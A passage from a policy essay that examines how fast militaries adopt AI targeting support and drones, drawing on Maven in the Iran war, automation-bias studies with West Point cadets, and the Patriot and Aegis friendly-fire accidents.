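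Other law and policy still apply to the strike, and the directive was never a ban. When the Pentagon updated it in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who led the office responsible, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon. In June 2026 a Pentagon official made a broader claim, telling NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's central definition, which describes weapons that need no further human intervention.

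CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon in its own right. This would close the gap for a future system that assigns drones to targets by itself. It would do less about Maven, because the proposed definition still applies only when there is no operator. CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a much wider rule that might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

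Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds that people routinely mix up terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and recommends that the Pentagon tighten its definitions.

President Donald Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it. That deadline passed in early September, and no new public version appears to have followed. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

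Congress has begun to draft rules that would cover decision support directly. The Senate's defence policy bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not explain what that means, NOTUS reported. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Both provisions might still allow an officer to approve a target list after only a glance.

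Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, doubts in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that requiring a human in the loop is much of a safeguard. Kahn gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely than they would, but who must still watch the launch closely. The Navy could write that rule because it knew exactly what the computer did well. Commanders using Maven need similar knowledge about each kind of recommendation, and a general requirement for human judgement does not supply it.

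### From an Army exercise to Iran

The first impressive numbers came from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed its use of Maven over several years before the war. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a 20-person team did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports instead that the corps cut the time needed by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100, both claims may come from a single staffing figure. The corps got these results in a trial, without the confusion of war, and the comparison does not show whether the smaller team checked targets as well as the larger one did.

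Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, on how AI increased the number of targets staff could process in a day. Software that recognises objects in images raised it from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude, which streamlined the operators' work, raised it to 5,000.

The American campaign against Iran put the system to use on a large scale:

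- The US military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).
- It struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, by Steckler's account.
- Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, called the opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq.

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, a small fraction of the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process. After the first day, aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets probably limited the campaign more than the speed of the staff did. Some of the time saved could then have gone into checking, but the official figures do not show whether it did.

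The time available for checking shrinks quickly as the number of targets rises. Suppose that a 20-person team works 12-hour shifts and does nothing but review targets:

20 people × 12 hours × 60 minutes = 14,400 minutes a day.

At 100 targets a day, each gets 144 minutes of review, compared with about 14 minutes at 1,000 and less than three at 5,000. A real headquarters can assign more reviewers, but it then loses part of the staff savings that made the system attractive.

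Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in the campaign without bringing strategic success or changing how the United States fights. Steckler compares the campaign with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of progress. Joshi likewise sees "operational excellence" but no explanation of how destroying the targets would achieve the war's aims.

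It would be unfair to blame Maven for this, since it helps staff hit what commanders have decided to hit, and no targeting system could have supplied a workable aim for the war. The campaign weakens the claim, made by some advocates of military AI, that whoever processes targets fastest will win. It is weaker evidence about a war with an opponent that can hide and strike back as quickly, where a slow staff might lose its own aircraft before it found the enemy's launchers.

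### Target recommendations in Gaza

Israel's armed forces have used two recommendation systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. According to Kahn and colleagues, the systems between them generate target recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Nobody seriously disputes that Israel used such tools, but people disagree about what its officers did with the results.

Early reports described operators who had only seconds to approve a target Lavender had picked out. Kahn and colleagues think this account was probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting in The Washington Post, they argue that the strikes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept, which makes this a question of rules of engagement. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) still uses the account of hurried approvals as an example but notes that it is politically contested.

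If 90 percent of the names on a list of 10,000 are correct, the list contains 1,000 people who should not be on it. A reviewer who sees mostly the same data as the software may not be able to tell which ones, however long the review lasts. A commander who accepts 90 percent accuracy has made a decision about civilian deaths. Rules of engagement are the natural place to make that decision openly, because the people who set them answer for it.

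### The school at Minab

Early in the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Defense One reports 175 dead, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports nearly 200 civilians killed. According to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, the building once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base, which fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and staff designated the school as a target.

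The sources agree that the data was outdated but differ on why this led to a fatal strike. Defense One concludes that Central Command failed to compare the agency's record with newer imagery because targeting moved faster than people could verify. RUSI calls the strike a human error and suspects that cuts to the offices that work to reduce civilian harm made it more likely. It thinks AI tools almost certainly played some part in tracking the target, modelling it or choosing a weapon for it, but considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

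Speed cannot have created the mistake, because the record had been wrong for about ten years, most of them without any rush. Staff may have approved the target before the war, since they also use Maven to prepare targets in peacetime. Haste may still have removed the last chance to catch the error, depending on who reviewed the school, when, and with which images, which investigators could establish from the targeting records. Until they publish those findings, Minab is good evidence that fast targeting can carry an old error through to a strike, but only weakly supports the claim that AI caused this one.

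The same technology could also have helped. Software that compares recent satellite images with old records could mark every building that has gained a fence or a playground since the last human check. Staff would need orders to run it and a rule that marked buildings come off the target list until someone has checked them.

### A strategy that treats delay as the greater risk

On 9 January, seven weeks before the war, the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name for itself, adopted an AI strategy in a memo signed by Hegseth. The memo orders the military to become an "AI-first" force, describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". It says the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people intend, though Hegseth does not define it.

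The memo contains several orders that affect decision support:

- The Pentagon should be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Officials must clear away "blockers", a category that includes testing and certification, and weigh risks as if the country were at war.
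- One of seven leading projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

In a speech, Hegseth also called such barriers "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board's reach extends only to non-statutory barriers. On a plain reading, these include Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy. The Senate's bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, putting them beyond the board's reach.

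Hegseth's argument has some force. An army that spends five years certifying a tool may face a rival that has already used it for four, and Steckler accepts that in a fight for survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. But the memo applies one judgement about risk to everything from office chatbots to targeting, though mistakes in these uses have very different consequences. It also tells officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and its effect on missions. Errors might count as part of that effect, but the memo never mentions them.

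The strategy handles doctrine better than its tone suggests. It gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to name an officer to develop AI tools alongside ways of fighting, which could shorten internal lag. It also makes exercises without meaningful use of AI subject to a funding review, which is less helpful because staffs also need to practise without the software. Otherwise they will have nothing to compare it with and no way to work when it fails.

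The 30-day target also makes procedures harder to write. If AI companies released a better model every three months, the staff would go through three during a 300-day joint revision, and each might make different mistakes. Officers could still learn from a manual how to check a recommendation, but not how often to expect a wrong one.

According to a War on the Rocks assessment, the Pentagon was right to remove many old barriers over the previous 18 months, but its ability to evaluate what it deploys had not kept up. The Pentagon had halved its operational testing office the year before.

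### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Researchers have tested how people respond to advice from AI, though seldom with soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022 and published the results in 2024. The participants came from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and from cities in China and Russia.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After answering, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.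 In a control condition, participants received no advice.

Automation bias was worst among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew more. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 students on a compulsory course, and 236 completed it for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

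| Result | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice when they received it | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make an error by following the algorithm. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less tested one, while civilians treated the two almost the same. The researchers see signs that military education and familiarity with AI help people trust software about as much as it deserves, although they did not test the cause.

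A difference in skill is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has more reason to take advice than a cadet who usually can. The gap remained after the statistical model accounted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

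The last row of the table also needs caution. Under the study's design, 236 cadets judging five easier aircraft each should have received AI advice about 524 times, close to the 516 rounds the researchers counted. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice, so true aversion to algorithms is probably much rarer than 44 percent.

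Survey answers from cadets cannot show how a targeting staff behaves in the third week of a war. The cadets worked for about 12 minutes, with no fatigue, no superior waiting for a target list and no lives at stake. They had volunteered for the study, and most had never commanded anyone. The test also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software raised no alert.

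The test also made the software unusually unreliable, with about half of its advice wrong. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Maven may therefore be hardest to supervise when it is working well, because an officer who has seen 500 good recommendations has little reason to examine the next one.

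Training cannot protect against a bad order either. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior officers are at fault if they write procedures directing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The cadets' best habit, giving more weight to a well-tested system, also depends on someone having tested the system and described the testing honestly.

### The triage trap

In both experiments, participants saw every aircraft before they received any advice. A commander using a targeting system, however, may see only the targets the software has already chosen. Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the "triage trap". It differs from automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends, much as American Patriot crews in 2003 gave too little weight to evidence against their computer's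 classification.

Suppose software examines 400 buildings and shows an officer the ten most likely to be command posts. The officer rejects two and approves eight, which looks like careful review. The real command post was number 11, which ranked lower because the enemy had parked an ambulance outside it. The officer's record would contain no mistake to investigate, because nobody made a decision about number 11.

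In a training exercise Talbert observed, an AI system was searching hotel camera feeds for a role-player, who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. Working as designed, the system moved that camera's feed down its list, below others it scored as better matches. An analyst found the role-player only after a hint from another sensor, by rewinding the video and recognising an uneven walk. An enemy who learns what a system ranks highly could exploit it, and Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoy guns drew fire away from real ones.

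This evidence is thin, as Talbert partly concedes, and commanders have never seen everything. Intelligence officers left buildings off lists long before Maven. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer what other options were considered, and the officer usually remembers. With software, the rejected options may sit in a file that nobody opens, and the system can leave the same things off every list in every headquarters that uses it.

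More scepticism would not help an officer who has nothing else to look at. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show rival explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this costs time. Talbert also proposes three changes to procedure:

- The person who finds a target with AI should not be the one who authorises the attack.
- The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.
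- The decision-maker should state in one sentence why the target qualifies now.

Each rule has a drawback. Small units may lack a second person, and officers can end up copying the one-sentence reason from the last strike. Talbert would relax the rules for missile defence, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives, and keep them for planned strikes, where a staff has the most time and the delay should matter least.

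An army could measure the problem in an exercise before writing the rule. The organisers would hide a few known command posts and schools in the data, have one staff work with the software's short list and another with the full set, and count what each missed.

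## Whether slow uptake causes or prevents accidents

The simplest argument for slow uptake is that using fewer drones and targeting programs gives crews fewer chances to hit a friendly vehicle and staffs fewer recommendations to misjudge. A force that waits may also learn from other countries' mistakes.

The opposing argument is that if a war starts or looks close, a force that has fallen behind may have to take up new systems in a hurry. Soldiers who have barely trained with them would use them under pressure, next to units that have never seen them. The force may then have more accidents than it avoided by waiting in peacetime.

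Slow uptake can both cause and prevent accidents in the same force, so the net result depends on which effect is larger. The fullest evidence comes from air defence, where software has helped crews decide what to shoot at since the 1980s.

### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

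*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, thought the mode was poorly suited to lower altitudes, where the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

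The 1991 Gulf War persuaded the Army to trust automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. A ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to control each step of an interception, so crews had used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the problems people have supervising automated systems and urged caution, but the Army went on to give operators less training and staff its crews with less experienced people. By 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

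When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Army had operated Patriot for 19 years and had settled doctrine for it, so by the measure used here its internal lag was over. But that doctrine suited a heavy missile attack, and Iraq fired few missiles.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that in 30 days of the war coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crews probably stopped all nine. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and with about 60 batteries operating, the system had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

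When friendly flights far outnumber missiles, even very good software can produce a high share of false alarms. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that had learned to trust every alarm would fire at the friendly aircraft as well as the missiles.

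On 23 March a battery's computer classified an approaching aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew, which had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence and destroyed a British Tornado, killing both people on board. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

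After the Tornado's loss, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile but instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

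Hawley thinks the officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. Commanders had invented the standby procedure within days, and crews probably had little chance to practise it. The loss of the F/A-18 is a good example of a hurried change in procedure contributing to an accident, even though the weapon itself was old.

Hawley counts eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts twelve, apparently because he includes the F-16 incident. On Hawley's count, 18 percent of engagements were against friendly aircraft, while the rate per friendly flight was about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing accident rates needs to state the denominator.

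### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board's task force blamed equipment first. Aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The version used in 2003 performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The task force was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defence systems also shared too little data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Army had trained operators to trust the software, but its largely automatic procedures did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more control and returning aircraft to have safe corridors.

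The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training more harshly, faulting the emphasis on "rote drills" and concluding that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, quote the board and estimate that a novice at any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. They also observe that much of the Army's training ended after a fixed time, whether or not everyone had mastered the job.

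If a force waits, its government may be able to buy a missile battery in a crisis, but the crews would still need an estimated two years of practice. The estimate applies less to a simple reconnaissance drone, which a soldier can learn to fly much sooner.

After 2003 the Army added oversight to decisions to fire, taught trainees to question the computer's classifications and put incidents like those in Iraq into training exercises. The Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot launches. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley had an interest in showing that the Army should have listened to him, but the two official inquiries support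 much of his criticism.

### Aegis and the limits of doctrine

The Navy's Aegis system protects ships against aircraft and missiles. Like Patriot, it has a setting in which it fires automatically unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show that services can use similar technology in very different ways.

| | Army's Patriot in 2003 | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Can fire without human action | Yes | Yes |
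| Preferred practice | Automatic engagement | Decisions by people |
| Who identifies an aircraft | Mainly the computer | Several qualified sailors, even in automatic settings |
| Attitude in training | Trust the system | Expect equipment to fail |
| Mistaken shootdowns discussed here | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air airliner, 1988; F/A-18, 2024 |

The Navy's worst Aegis accident suggests that doctrine does not explain most of the Army's Patriot accidents, since Aegis crews should otherwise have been much safer. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter would. The crew would have spared the airliner if they had believed their computer, unlike the Patriot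 crews, who needed to doubt theirs.

Timing also weakens the comparison. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's scepticism with a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so the manual may partly reflect what the Navy learned from the accident. It warned that IFF equipment could malfunction, but it also told sailors who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That rule protects the ship but endangers any friendly pilot whose equipment has failed.

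After more than ten years of research, the Navy concluded that Aegis crews should train as teams and learn to adapt to ambiguous situations. Another accident showed how much that depends on having time to train. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected. The other passed a plane length or two behind its target. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

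Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their tracks, had failed for about three hours that evening, and that IFF equipment had been breaking down for weeks. The crew wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Navy commanders had also reassigned strike jets to air defence at short notice, which surprised the cruiser's captain. The strike group's watch officer let almost five minutes pass after the first report of the launch without ordering the ship to stop firing.

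The Gettysburg had entered the Red Sea only on 18 December. It had spent nearly 60 percent of its time at sea apart from the carrier, and one official complained that the group had practised together for only two days. "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," the official told investigators. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training together among the causes, along with a crew that did not challenge its leaders forcefully enough.

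Doctrine therefore seems to affect the kind of mistake a crew is likely to make more reliably than it prevents mistakes. The Army's default setting probably made the 2003 accidents more likely, because it left operators with little to do except object. But faulty identification equipment contributed in both 2003 and 2024, and the Gettysburg's crew trusted its machines too much even though the Navy teaches sailors not to. Nobody can say which service's doctrine is safer overall without knowing how many aircraft each has had to identify in combat, and under what conditions.

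### Faults that users find too late

Ding, a political scientist, traces the cause much further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Its contractors have usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, programmers write the software, and its users first try it near the end, when changing the design costs too much. Crews may receive confusing displays, programmers may never learn how crews really use the system, and faults that testers find may stay in place.

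Such a gap had already affected the Patriot in 1991. Its software lost accuracy when it ran for a long time without a restart, and a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had written a correction but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

Ding finds a similar problem behind the Vincennes shootdown. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, pressed for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left it out, so sailors had to calculate the rate during combat by comparing altitudes taken at different times. The Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Government auditors later found that crews in Aegis tests could roughly predict when and from where threats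 would come.

The third accident he describes is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The Navy had replaced the ship's mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. When it surveyed crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding contrasts this with Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works closely with users. During the 2021 Kabul evacuation, the unit's flight-planning tool struggled with the number of flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours with help from staff who were using it.

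The theory explains why hazards survive for years better than it explains why one of them leads to an accident on a particular day. The Pentagon bought much of its software by the waterfall process. Many of those systems presumably never shot down a friendly aircraft, but Ding does not compare them with his three failures. His Kessel Run case covers one short mission with planning software, as he acknowledges. He also concedes that the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown was hard to predict, which fits an older theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, fast-moving systems.

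Ding and Hawley both blame the waterfall process, but their agreement is not independent because Ding relies on Hawley for much of the Patriot case. They differ more over training. Ding doubts that experienced operators could have done much with such poor identification data and so little time, while Hawley puts more weight on crews' expertise. Better data would probably have helped most in the Tornado case. In the F/A-18 case, an officer who knew the system thoroughly might have avoided the order that led to the aircraft's loss.

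After the Gettysburg accident, the Navy spent $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis, a system it had operated for about four decades. This gives Ding some support. If Ding is right, long use makes a weapon safe only if users' complaints reach programmers who have the money to act on them. That is another reason to buy a small number early, because the few units that receive the equipment can report its faults before the design is final.

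### New weapons and late rules

In the clearest recent case of a weapon being used before procedures were in place, the US military shot down a small US Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, on 25 February 2026. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) also reports that two weeks earlier border officers had reportedly used the same type of laser, on loan from the Army, against an object that turned out to be a party balloon. An official had described that earlier incident as the first time anyone had fired a laser weapon at drones in the continental United States.

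Both of those targets were harmless, but two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and there may have been successful shots that nobody reported. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate how the agencies had coordinated, according to Reuters (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026) reports that in April the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration announced that they had completed a safety assessment and had proper protocols in place. Slower uptake would have prevented both mistakes, but having the same protocols in place two months earlier might also have prevented them.

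The Army's rules for sharing airspace with small drones have also lagged behind the drones. Army companies had flown small models such as the Raven since the mid-2000s, about two decades before the Army's airspace handbook of September 2025. In that handbook, Braszko and Marvel cite the Army's 2016 airspace manual throughout and note that their term for small drones was "not yet doctrinal". They also define two types of drone mission that the Army had not formalised, and let commanders define them locally. Two neighbouring battalions could therefore use the same phrase for flights at different heights.

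Units have filled some of the gaps themselves. *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* (Laga, 2026) describes a three-colour plan by helicopter crews supporting the armoured brigade that went to Hohenfels that April. Under "green", drones may fly up to 500 feet because no helicopters are due. Under "amber", they must stay clear of planned helicopter routes. "Red", for emergencies and sudden changes of mission, grounds all drones. A drone operator without a pilot's training can remember three colours while under attack, and the plan does not rely on radio links that an enemy could jam.

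The plan still needs people who understand it. An undated U.S. Army briefing on lessons from exercises warns that brigades train too little at home and that the one cell in a brigade that understands airspace is understaffed. The Army also had no formal course on using small drones in large numbers when Laga wrote in February. These gaps are evidence of a hazard, but they do not show how often helicopters and drones have collided or come close.

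Jamming adds another hazard in Ukraine, where drone crews on both sides use many of the same radio frequencies. A jammer that blocks a frequency blocks it for friendly drones too. A pilot whose screen goes blank may never learn whether the jammer was the enemy's or a neighbouring battalion's, so any count of drones lost to friendly jamming will be rough. Usually only the drone is lost, but a crew that loses its video feed may also miss an attack on its own infantry.

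The Iran war has produced friendly-fire losses of a more familiar kind. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, Washington time, the second day of the war. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and says all six crew members survived. Air Data News cites later reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired the missiles, though neither government had confirmed this.

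On 4 December the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary assessment was that another US aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). A full investigation was still under way, and it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16.

Neither incident is good evidence about slow uptake, because officials have not linked either to a new weapon or to software. Both show that well-practised air forces still make serious mistakes in war, which matters when estimating what steady peacetime use can achieve.

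### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how the two mechanisms trade off. Suppose two forces have the same drones. A "use" is one flight, and an accident is anything from a lost drone to an attack on friendly troops.

During five years of peace, the slow adopter uses the technology 1,000 times a year and the steady adopter uses it 10,000 times. Both have accidents in 0.1 percent of uses. If war then comes, each force uses the technology 50,000 times. The steady adopter's accident rate stays at 0.1 percent, but the slow adopter's rises to 0.5 percent because its crews are inexperienced.

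| | Slow adopter | Steady adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in five years of peace | 5 | 50 |
| Additional accidents if war comes | 250 | 50 |
| Total without war | 5 | 50 |
| Total with war | 255 | 100 |

Slow uptake saves 45 accidents in peacetime and costs 200 extra in war. If *p* is the chance of war, the expected totals are:

Slow adopter: 5 + 250*p*

Steady adopter: 50 + 50*p*

Slow and steady uptake give the same number of expected accidents when the chance of war, *p*, is 45 ÷ 200 = 22.5 percent. Slow uptake gives fewer only below that figure. A country that puts the chance at 5 percent would expect 17.5 accidents from slow uptake and 52.5 from steady uptake. A country that puts it at 40 percent would expect 105 from slow uptake and 70 from steady uptake.

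The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Slow adopter has fewer expected accidents if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Slow adopter's wartime rate is 1% | 10% |
| Slow adopter's wartime rate is 0.2% | 90% |
| Steady adopter's wartime rate also rises, to 0.3% | 45% |
| Each force makes 500,000 uses in the war | 2.25% |
| Each force makes 10,000 uses in the war | Any level |
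| Slow adopter's rate falls to 0.1% after its first 10,000 wartime uses | Any level |

Half a million uses is plausible, since Ukraine's forces were using more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. In a war on that scale, steady uptake leads to fewer expected accidents even if the chance of fighting is small. But in the last row, where crews need only 10,000 flights to catch up, the slow adopter has 90 wartime accidents instead of 250, and waiting produces fewer accidents even if war is certain.

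The most useful thing to measure is therefore how quickly crews learn, and the evidence is mixed. An American company at Hohenfels learned to hide its vehicles better within hours, but Patriot operators may need years to become expert, partly because they have to learn about rare failures that a crew might not see in a decade of service.

### What the example leaves out

The table counts every accident equally, so a drone crash on a training range has the same weight as the shootdown of Flight 655, which killed 290 people. Peacetime accidents with small drones are likely to do little harm, because crews usually practise without explosives and away from other troops. Wartime accidents are more likely to kill. If each wartime accident counted as ten peacetime ones, the threshold would fall from 22.5 percent to 2.25 percent.

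With AI decision support, steady use may raise the wartime accident rate instead of keeping it low. A staff can practise with targeting software in peacetime without striking anyone, so mistakes do almost no harm if someone notices them. But if nobody does, automation bias could grow over the years.

Something like this happened with Patriot. Its crews had used the system for years, and the Army relaxed its caution and cut training because of the system's success in 1991. The example keeps the steady adopter's wartime rate at 0.1 percent, which assumes that a force always learns the right lesson from experience. A force does so only if it looks for near misses and acts on them, and by 2003 the Army had ignored both the close calls of 1991 and repeated failures of IFF equipment in exercises.

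The slow adopter also has choices that the example rules out. It could give all 1,000 of its yearly flights to one battalion, which would fly often enough to become skilled and could then train others. It could practise in simulators, although Hawley notes that it is difficult to train people in simulators for the extreme situations in which they most need to intervene. Or it could avoid drone accidents by going to war without the new drones, but its soldiers would rely on artillery and aircraft, which also hit friendly troops, and more soldiers might die because they could not see the enemy coming.

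Finally, the calculation treats the chance of war as the same for both forces, although a rival may be more willing to attack a force that has fallen behind, or more alarmed by one that has kept up.

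## Whether slow uptake makes escalation more likely

How quickly a force adopts drones and AI may affect both the chance of war and how far a small clash spreads. Commanders may face a drone incident with no agreed response. Slow uptake could be safer if automated systems would otherwise react to each other before leaders can intervene. But a force that has fallen behind may strike early or rely on nuclear threats because it doubts it can win any other way.

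### Russian drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Poland's deputy prime minister counted 19 border breaches and cited an assessment by Polish and NATO air forces that they were deliberate (Sikorski 2025, *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Radosław Sikorski*). Russia said it had been aiming at targets in Ukraine (Good Morning America 2025). *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang 2025) gives a later count of 21 drones, of which Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three.

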